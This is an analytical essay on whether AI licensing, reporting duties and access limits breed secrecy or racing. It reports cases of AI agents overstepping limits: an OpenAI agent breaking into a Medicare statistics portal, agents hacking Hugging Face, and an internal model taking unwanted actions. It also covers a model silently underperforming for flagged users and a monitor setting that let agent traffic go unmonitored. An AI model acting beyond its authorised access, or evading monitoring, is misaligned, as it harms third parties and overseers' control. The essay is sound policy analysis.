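# Do precautionary AI restrictions increase secrecy, distrust or racing?

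## The restrictions in question and the claim that they backfire

Precautionary AI restrictions are limits that a government or company places on developing, releasing or obtaining AI to prevent a harm that no one has yet shown to be real. They range from a company's decision not to publish a model to a government's refusal to let another country buy chips. Supporters worry that AI could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon or escape human control, and they want to act before the first case. Critics reply that such restrictions can make developers hide their work, make states suspect each other and speed up the competition that makes AI dangerous. The strongest version of this criticism is that restrictions backfire, leaving the risk they target higher than it would have been without them.

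Most of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by using a huge body of text to adjust billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. The finished weights are effectively a single computer file. As Cole Salvador points out in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, whoever copies that file has, for practical purposes, trained the model without paying for it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run. Once someone has downloaded such an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall it.

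Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define the frontier more narrowly in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They reserve the term for models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" makes their approach precautionary. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities a new model will have, so they advise regulators to assume that the next state-of-the-art generation might qualify. Some of the authors would have preferred to define the frontier by whether a project goes beyond existing systems, without reference to danger.

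A regulator who wants to intervene before training starts needs something to measure by then. Anderljung and colleagues suggest training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating point operations (FLOP), and give 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold. The 2023 US executive order on AI used the same number for its reporting requirements. The order also required operators to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster, running at full capacity, would reach the threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

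A compute threshold is simple and objective, and a firm that can afford that much compute can probably afford the paperwork. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. By the estimate Salvador uses, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so dangerous models can end up below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lets more and more firms exceed it. The regulator then has good reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it.

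### Licensing, monitoring and access control

Licensing means that a developer may train or release a model only with an authority's prior approval. Aviation has worked this way for decades. A manufacturer brings a design to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the two work out tests for the prototype. The manufacturer may build and sell the aircraft only after the FAA has checked the results. The FAA can also ground an aircraft type later, as it did with the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers requiring approval for AI at three points: training, release of the weights, and access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. When Salvador wrote in 2024, US law required approval at none of these points, and any firm could train a model of any size.

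Monitoring gathers information about AI development but does not by itself forbid anything. For example, the 2023 executive order required anyone with a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the federal government. Other forms of monitoring include audits, inspections and chip tracking.

Access control limits who may use a model, hold its weights or buy the hardware to build one. OpenAI offered two levels of access to its language model GPT-3. According to Tech Policy Press, anyone willing to pay could enter prompts on a website and read the responses, but only Microsoft had access to the underlying network.

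### Who limits whom

The same tool can have quite different effects depending on who holds it, so it helps to sort restrictions a second way.

| Who limits whom | Example | Restraint or denial |
|---|---|---|
| A company limits itself | OpenAI holds back its model GPT-2 in 2019 | Restraint, though outsiders go without the model |
| A state limits its own firms | Reporting duties in the US executive order of 2023 | Restraint by the state, an outside rule for the firm |
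| States limit each other by agreement | A treaty that caps both sides' weapons | Restraint on each side |
| A state denies technology to a rival | US controls on chip exports to China, from 2022 | Denial |

Restrictions can limit either the actor that adopts them (restraint) or someone else (denial), and the two could backfire in different ways. A firm under a domestic licence might hide a project from its own regulator. A state that cannot buy chips has no such regulator to deceive, but it is tempted to build its own chips and to assume the worst about the seller. Evidence of one effect is therefore weak evidence of the other.

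Real proposals don't always fit a single category in the table. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued for licensing before the Senate in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues quote him as saying that powerful models "can't be freely shared around the world, including to our competitors". Such a rule would both restrain American firms and deny models to foreign ones. Salvador likewise recommends approval before training partly because it would protect models from theft by foreign states, and Mark and Scher expect approval rules to strengthen US competitiveness. A foreign official who read these passages could reasonably classify American licensing as denial, whatever its proponents' main purpose.

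### GPT-2 and the first version of the claim

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and in the same post declined to release the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says that people could use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI gave researchers a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights.

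OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the result. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to allow time for discussion. It also asked governments to start measuring the capabilities and spread of AI systems, which makes the post an early call for monitoring as well as a case of access control. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing a family of models gradually from small to large, with time after each step to look at the consequences. It made a version with 345 million parameters public and gave selected partners the bigger ones. It released the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

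Two graduate students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, had already rebuilt the training data, published it as OpenWebText and trained their own copy of the model, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). Four years later, people were still downloading the dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

The claim that precaution leads to secrecy and then to racing appeared in 2019, in the same month as the announcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, agreed that the dangers deserved a debate. But private labs already had reasons to keep code and data to themselves, even though an open research culture encouraged them to share. EFF worried that a respected lab had now made withholding look responsible, which could lead to fewer publications and "a world that resembles an arms race between corporate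 giants".

Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, shared the fear that other labs would follow OpenAI, and distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. He argued that society has little choice but to restrict access to destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, because knowing about them will not save anyone from fallout. Deceptive technologies such as Photoshop, however, lose much of their force once people know that the deception is possible. He put GPT-2 in the deceptive group and recommended publicity over suppression, with at most a short delay and a fixed release date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended OpenAI on the ground that fake text had never been so easy to generate and that society had never depended so much on social media for its facts.

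At the end of the nine months, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. That fits equally well with the view that caution worked and the view that there had been little to be cautious about.

### The licensing debate of 2023

Four years later, the debate had moved from what companies should publish to what governments should allow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in their framework for an AI law. Anderljung and colleagues set out the idea most carefully in a white paper. They would require a licence to deploy the riskiest models widely, and perhaps also to develop them, because someone can steal or leak a model before its release and companies use models internally before selling them. They thought that requiring licences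 for the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

Supporters of licensing, as well as its opponents, worry that it could backfire. The same authors listed ways their proposal might go wrong. Companies could move to places with looser rules. Licensed firms could gain too much power or capture the regulator. Compliance costs could fall on safety research, which would worsen the problem the rules address. The authors had remedies for some of these risks. For example, if rules cover which models people in a country may use, a company gains little by moving its offices.

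The best-known opponents were the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Their essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* makes two separate arguments.

The first problem is enforcement. Malicious developers will ignore a licensing rule, so the state has to monitor data centres, and more of them as training gets cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They also estimate that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, cost less than $1 million to train. That estimate is reasonable but a little low. Falcon took 384 chips for 60 days, about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the rental prices they cite, before bulk discounts. They conclude that licensing would delay the problem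 by a few years at most.

They also argue that licensing may increase risk by concentrating the industry. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, a single security flaw exposes all of them. An applicant whom the model rejects once may be rejected everywhere. A handful of firms decide what chatbots will discuss and gain more influence with the politicians who regulate them.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* is largely a response to objections of this kind. It sets out a scheme of approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. A firm would apply for permission before starting a training run above the compute threshold. During training, the firm and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment for each. The firm could deploy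 the model only after it had passed, and only under certain conditions. The regulator could later inspect the firm or withdraw the approval.

Salvador then grades the objections as shallow, blurry or deep. He rates the objection about secret training as shallow because few data centres can handle a frontier training run, cloud companies can check who their customers are, and inspectors can visit. He also rates the objection about burdens on small firms as shallow, since few small firms train at the frontier and the state can subsidise those that do. This only partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan, because subsidies help entrants with fees but don't prevent thousands of applications from sharing one model's flaws.

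Salvador more or less concedes the point about falling costs. He cites a projection that a model with the capabilities implied by the threshold, which cost over $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028, and he rates the problem deep. Two more of his deep problems bear on secrecy and racing. The first is that a firm could deploy an unapproved model internally, where outsiders would struggle to notice. The second is that approval takes time. The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, needed a median of 11 months to review a new drug in 2022, down from 32.5 months in 1980. By Salvador's reckoning no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year, so a review at that speed would use up nearly the whole lead.

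Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues later extended the argument from licensing to any limit on access to a model's inner workings. Such limits could stifle innovation, increase secrecy about how models operate and concentrate power, according to Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn't improve security*, a summary of their article in *Science*. They ask regulators to consider marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. For many threats they found little evidence of added danger, though they accept that closed models are the better choice in some areas. Their evidence comes from models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, and marginal risk must be measured again whenever capabilities change.

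Jack Clark, who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, ended up between the two camps. In remarks that Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, Clark warns that governments will keep whatever power over AI people give them today and may gain more. He still supports the 2019 request that governments monitor the technology. The two sides have since had actual measures to argue about, namely chip export controls and the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models.

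### The claim, premise by premise

Written out, the claim has three premises:

1. A restriction changes the incentives of the developers or states that it affects.
2. The changed incentives produce concealment, suspicion or haste.
3. The risk added in this way exceeds the risk that the restriction removes.

If all three hold, the restriction backfires. Hardly anyone disputes the first, since changing incentives is the purpose of a restriction. The second is a factual question, and the answer may well differ between a reporting duty and an export ban. Critics tend to stop at the second, but Salvador's own cautionary example shows why the third matters too. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in ordinary driving, so emission limits did lead to concealment. That doesn't show that the air was dirtier than it would have been without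 the limits.

The third premise is therefore that the restriction adds more risk than it removes. Kapoor and Narayanan's two arguments fit together here. If enforcement is poor, licensing removes little risk, which by itself only makes it useless. But when licensing removes almost no risk, even a modest added risk from concentration or secrecy is enough to make it backfire. Someone who thinks enforcement can work would have to be shown a much larger added risk before giving up on licences.

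Secrecy, in this argument, is the deliberate withholding of information about AI development from people who would otherwise have it. It matters who those people are, because a firm can report fully to its regulator while telling the public nothing. Anderljung and colleagues want regulators to guard what firms report for this reason. Sometimes secrecy is the restriction itself. Mark and Scher examine a scheme under which the US government would classify AI research as it classifies nuclear research, and they point to physicists who chose to withhold results before any government told them to. One of the unpublished papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists, whose own measurements were wrong, gave up on graphite for the rest of the war. Secrecy of that sort can count towards R.

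Distrust is one party's expectation, strong enough to change its behavior, that another will break its word or use its capabilities against it.

An arms race is a contest in which states build up capabilities with military value because each fears what the other will do with a lead. In ordinary commercial competition, companies compete for customers and profit, and the loser forfeits a market rather than its security. Racing means giving up safety for speed because a rival might get there first, and it can occur in either kind of contest. Salvador cites press reports that OpenAI pressed its safety team to hurry through testing to meet a launch date. That looks like racing, though there was no foreign enemy involved and the United States had no licensing rule that could have provoked it. The "arms race between corporate giants" that EFF feared is also commercial competition, but with more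 secrecy.

### Four tests of causation

Secrecy and haste have plenty of causes besides restrictions, so a critic has to show that the restriction produced the response. Four questions help:

1. Did the response follow the restriction?
2. Did the actors name the restriction as their reason?
3. Was the response already under way?
4. What would have happened without the restriction?

No single answer is enough to decide a case. Actors have motives to give false reasons, as when a chip maker wants a rule repealed. The last question always requires some guesswork, which a comparison with a similar firm or country not subject to the rule can reduce.

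EFF's prediction about GPT-2 is a fair test of the claim that restrictions backfire. The order of events fits the prediction, since OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and later kept GPT-3's weights from everyone except Microsoft. But OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, at prices from a tenth of a cent to 7 cents for roughly a thousand words, so it had an obvious commercial motive for not giving the model away. The trend toward closure was also older than the restriction. OpenAI had written in its charter, nearly a year before GPT-2, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and EFF itself observed that private labs already had reasons to hold back. Others in the field kept releasing models at least until November 2019, when OpenAI noted that language models larger than GPT-2 had come out since August. OpenAI's example may have made later closure easier to defend,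 but it would probably have closed GPT-3 anyway because it had a product to sell.

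## Whether licensing and reporting duties make developers more secretive

An AI developer can hide that a project exists, how capable its model is, how it built the model, and what went wrong along the way. A single rule can reduce secrecy about some of these and increase it about others. A duty to report accidents, for example, may reveal failures but also give a firm a reason to hide a project in which accidents are likely. The reasons for secrecy also differ, since a firm has reason to hide its training methods from competitors, who could copy them, and its accidents from regulators, customers and courts.

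Outsiders can do without some of this information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts what developers should disclose about the models they use in-house into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Training methods are not a separate category. Some of the disclosures would go into public documents and others into private reports to regulators. A firm that keeps its training methods secret but reports the rest in confidence probably does little harm to safety. A firm that hides capabilities and failures from everybody is more worrying, and critics make three arguments that restrictions produce such firms.

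### Penalties for finding danger

A developer mostly learns that its model is dangerous by testing it. If a bad result leads to a refused licence, a delay or a lawsuit, the developer can avoid trouble by testing less. If it does, a rule meant to uncover danger leaves everyone, including the developer, knowing less about it.

People do behave this way in experiments. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises research on variants of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Players used uncertainty as an excuse for selfish choices while still appearing fair. Broader reviews found that people also put off getting information that would impose obligations on them. These findings are about individuals, though. Unlike a player in a game, a company has reasons to test, since it needs to know whether its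 product works and employs people to find faults.

The weakest premise in the argument that reporting duties encourage secrecy is that developers may choose not to test for dangers. A rule can require the test itself, as aircraft certification does, so that skipping it is also a violation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger when they have no duty to document it. They give the example of Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the causes, because doing so was not in its public-relations interest.

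So the argument is strongest against a rule that penalises bad findings but not missing ones. Licensing would make a bad result more damaging to a developer, since it could block a product altogether. But none of the laws discussed below requires a licence, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears more on reporting duties than on licensing.

### The Medicare portal and other late disclosures

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation when it broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, but no patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian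 time, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later. On 10 September, after another 29 days, the company emailed the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the following afternoon. The news did not reach the prime minister's office until 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

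The first and longest gap arose because OpenAI had not detected the breach. It found the breach only while reviewing old training incidents, after news that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the second gap to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned to inform people even with partial information. He didn't mention fear of punishment, but a company that feared prosecution would be unlikely to say so. The fact that OpenAI sent the email is a better reason to doubt the fear explanation, because Kwon agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents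 by Australian inquiry* reports.

After OpenAI volunteered the information, it faced an inquiry into whether prosecutors could charge it with a crime, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). This is closer to what critics of penalties have in mind, because another developer might conclude that silence is safer. Albanese complained mainly about the delay and the generic inbox, and a penalty for lateness would encourage faster reporting. But the government's task force is also considering whether the intrusion itself was an offence, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and a firm cannot avoid that charge by reporting quickly.

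OpenAI has continued to look for incidents involving its agents. By the time of the October hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents and was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records, going back to November 2025, for others. This is only weak evidence against the penalty argument, because governments were already watching OpenAI closely and the argument is about developers that nobody suspects yet.

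In a second case, OpenAI was not forthcoming. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, after rebuilding its deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It blamed the lack of a standard and wrote that it was "past time" to define when and how companies share such incidents, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* reports. Later that month, it promised to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. If the lack of a standard really was the cause, a reporting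 rule would have helped.

The Australian emails also show that governments have their own reasons for secrecy. Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before Canberra was ready. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Reporting to a government therefore doesn't guarantee that the public will hear. In the United States, even the capability threshold in the 2026 executive order is classified.

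### Strong models kept in-house

The second argument is that rules that take effect when a model is released could encourage a firm to keep its best model for itself. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain why in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Many duties apply only on release, and a firm can get much of a model's value without releasing it, above all by using it to speed up its own research. Outsiders also have trouble noticing an unreleased model, because users, researchers and journalists can't scrutinise it as they would a public one.

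Internal models can also be riskier. Developers often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them change company code or start training runs. A rule that led developers to keep more models internal would subject those models to fewer safeguards and less outside scrutiny.

A federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would forbid deployment that does not comply with its terms. But it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover systems used only internally. Regulators could demand code, training data and weights from any covered developer, but they would first have to know which developers to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a highly capable internal system undetected for years unless an employee spoke up or the company released it.

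State laws leave developers less room to avoid reporting by keeping a model in-house. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require a public report before a developer releases a new frontier model. Both also require large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A large developer that keeps a model in-house therefore avoids the public report but must still send the summaries. How much else it avoids depends partly on the meaning of "extensively". Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, and nobody has settled how much use it covers.

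The argument's weak point is its assumption that the law changes whether a developer releases a model. A developer that withholds a model gives up the income from selling it, so avoiding a report would have to be worth more than that income. If internal use is valuable enough to justify the loss, it is valuable enough without the rule too. Companies were also using their models internally before these laws existed, so they could not have been doing it to evade them. In April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that governance of internal deployment "appears absent".

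OpenAI's unreleased models fit this reading. In May 2026 the company announced that an internal model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that this model, built to work alone for very long periods, had taken unwanted actions during internal use. OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught the behavior. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The public therefore learned without a release that the model existed, what it could do and some of what had gone wrong, but OpenAI chose when to disclose this and in how much detail.

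Two later cases are similar. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In October, according to The Next Web, the company published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. The reported reason for shelving Astra was safety rather than a reporting duty, and OpenAI would not have published the papers if it were trying to conceal the ability of the model that wrote them.

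Companies will probably keep strong models in-house for long periods, whatever the law on releases. This is still a real problem, though not the one critics describe. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. That is a good reason for rules to cover internal use, rather than for having no rules.

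### Limits that users could not see

Restrictions can also make users distrust a developer. On this argument, if a developer limits what some people can do with a model and doesn't tell them when the limit applies, those who find out start to doubt its other assurances, including those about safety.

The main example is Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026. Requests about advanced AI development could trigger a hidden safeguard. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model. WinBuzzer (2026) describes altered answers for users whom Anthropic suspected of distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page safety document, but it did not notify users when their requests triggered the safeguard.

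If a model sometimes underperforms on purpose and this isn't disclosed, outside testers will underestimate it. Even when Anthropic did record a switch to another model, the record was hard to find. When a filter flagged a prompt in Anthropic's programming tool, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the tool noted the change in a separate log rather than in the answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. The access limit made the model's capability harder for outsiders to measure, which is the best support in this episode for the claim that restrictions increase secrecy.

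But Anthropic could keep the restriction without hiding it. Within two days of the release, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, though the limits themselves stayed. Customers who connect their own software to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. People can probe a visible safeguard more easily, and WinBuzzer mentions that it may also flag more innocent requests while Anthropic improves its filters. Anthropic evidently decided that telling users about the restriction was worth these drawbacks.

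No law required the hidden safeguard. Anthropic gave a commercial reason, that its terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, and a security reason, that it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up. It is hard to know whether the episode did lasting damage. Matthew Ferren, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, warns that allies will not adopt a model whose developer can silently throttle it. His prediction is hard to check because the US government cut off foreign users of the same model a few days after its release.

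### Competition as the older cause

Much of the industry's secrecy comes from commercial competition rather than regulation. According to Casper and colleagues, the code, models and methods behind most state-of-the-art systems were broadly available before 2020. Developers then became more selective about what they released, as when OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed. The laws came years later, so they cannot have started the trend, although they could have added to it.

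Competition and regulation also give developers reasons to hide different things. A firm in a commercial race hides how it built its model but advertises what the model can do, because capability attracts customers and investors, whereas a firm that mainly feared a regulator would play capability down. OpenAI's announcements about its unreleased models fit the first pattern much more closely. Secrecy about accidents is harder to attribute, since both motives favour it. A company that is slow to admit that its AI agents broke into someone's computers could be afraid of the regulator, its customers or both.

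Racing may also encourage firms to mislead governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. An independent expert questioned the three lead facilitators about patterns they had seen between 2020 and 2024. They recalled that companies generally fell into a race, stressed safety when talking to governments and often gave it low priority internally. They also recalled that deception was common even where the players had agreed to slow down. Because these are facilitators' recollections of a game designed to resemble a race, they show that the behavior comes naturally to players, but not how often real companies do it.

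### What reporting duties bring out

Defenders of reporting duties reply that the duties lead developers to disclose information they would not otherwise disclose. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its safety practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI published it after the rules were introduced and gave them as the reason. It is less clear how much the document added, because it applies parts of a safety framework that OpenAI already had.

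The duties vary a good deal. The table draws mostly on Kwon and Casper, who compared the rules as they stood in January 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |
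| Models in internal use | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | A general safety framework; the detailed report comes when a model goes on the market |
| Who decides when a changed model needs new disclosure | The developer, by criteria it publishes | The developer, by criteria it publishes | The developer, who judges whether the change is material |
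| Independent check | None | None | Qualified outside evaluators test models |

New York requires large developers to register, so the state knows who they are. California has no register, but it protects employees who report wrongdoing if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers there must also give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent. Kwon and Casper caution that a whistleblower must still recognise the problem and accept a risk to their career, and that regulators in both states receive summaries without the underlying data. The regulators therefore could not check whether a reassuring summary was accurate.

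Coverage is another weakness. SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI hack of 2026, an omission that State Senator Scott Wiener calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Developers may also fail to comply even when a duty is clear. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, though no court has confirmed a breach of the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

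The Medicare dates give a rough idea of how much sooner a deadline could make developers report. If Australia had required developers to report breaches within 15 days of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit would have brought the report forward by nearly four weeks. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI had not documented the breach, so requiring developers to monitor their own agents might matter more than a strict deadline.

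OpenAI has since asked for something like this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants California to amend SB 53 to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including break-ins at other organisations. It also told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting. Such statements are easy to make, but a company that has already had to admit its failures does benefit if its competitors have to admit theirs. This is one way a reporting duty can make openness less of a disadvantage.

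### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Independent audits are one way to check what developers report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts examine a developer's non-public information, including its internal models and safety decisions, and publish their conclusions without revealing the secrets. A developer could then protect its training methods without also hiding dangers. They define four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and only at the fourth can an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so a determined developer could probably still fool its auditor.

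The same proposal includes safe harbours, which would legally protect auditors and researchers who test models in good faith and follow established practices. A researcher who finds a flaw could report it with less fear of a lawsuit. The protection would not cover a developer's own misconduct, so it only partly answers the argument about penalties for finding danger.

Embedded evaluators work at the company's offices with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two trials. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agent traffic, so that the traffic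 was much less likely to be monitored. METR said that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have had great difficulty spotting this. An ordinary reporting duty would not have revealed it, since Anthropic could not report a weakness it did not know about.

The second trial showed how much an outside investigation depends on access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and the material was so extensive that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has promised a continuing arrangement.

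These promises bring back the problem of penalties for finding danger. An evaluator may discover that a company's public assurances were false, and a court may force the evaluator to hand over its records. A US federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, developers who accept them take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect fewer developers to take part or allow deep access as a result.

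Suggested protections for developers include confidentiality agreements, limited redaction, a chance to correct errors before publication, and exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings appear. Exit clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would also let it suppress the most important reports. Compulsory scrutiny deals with the imbalance more directly, because a developer gains no advantage over others by refusing. Illinois' SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

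## Whether knowing less about rivals makes a race more dangerous

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a mathematical model in which secrecy makes some races safer and others more dangerous. Critics of AI restrictions often assume that secrecy makes a race more dangerous, which is true only if competitors take more risks when they know less about each other. The race for the atomic bomb, which the paper also discusses, suggests that they do. The US government pressed on partly because it could not tell how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. But knowledge can start a race too, as in another case the paper discusses. The United States was in no hurry with its satellite programme until the Soviet Union publicly put Sputnik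 into orbit in October 1957.

### Which kinds of openness worsen a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if AI developers became more open. His answer depends on what they share.

Bostrom worries most about the sharing of scientific findings and source code. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. A developer with a narrow lead could then lose it by pausing. Suppose that making an advanced system controllable takes six months of work after the rest of it is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can do the work and still come first, but one that is a month ahead has to choose between the work and its lead. A safety measure that makes the system slower forces a similar choice. He expects that a large enough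 group of close competitors would include at least one willing to go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom considers openness about safety methods, on the other hand, "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful for safety work, because a developer soon finds out whether its system works but can more easily fool itself about whether the system is safe. Bostrom also generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, because a competitor that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners.

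He is less sure about capabilities, meaning what a developer's systems can do and how soon it expects to improve them. This information helps governments and the public prepare, but it could also intensify the race.

Publishing today's findings does little harm if dangerous AI is a long way off, because they will have spread by then anyway. A developer could be open at first and become secretive later, but its rivals could then no longer count on it to share the benefits. Bostrom was writing when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their research, and his case for early openness weakens as dangerous AI gets closer.

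On this analysis, a restriction that leads developers to keep their algorithms secret would slow the race. The critics' argument is stronger for safety methods, which developers should share, but uncertain for capabilities. Bostrom's doubt about capabilities comes from an earlier model he helped write.

### A race that the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x, equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

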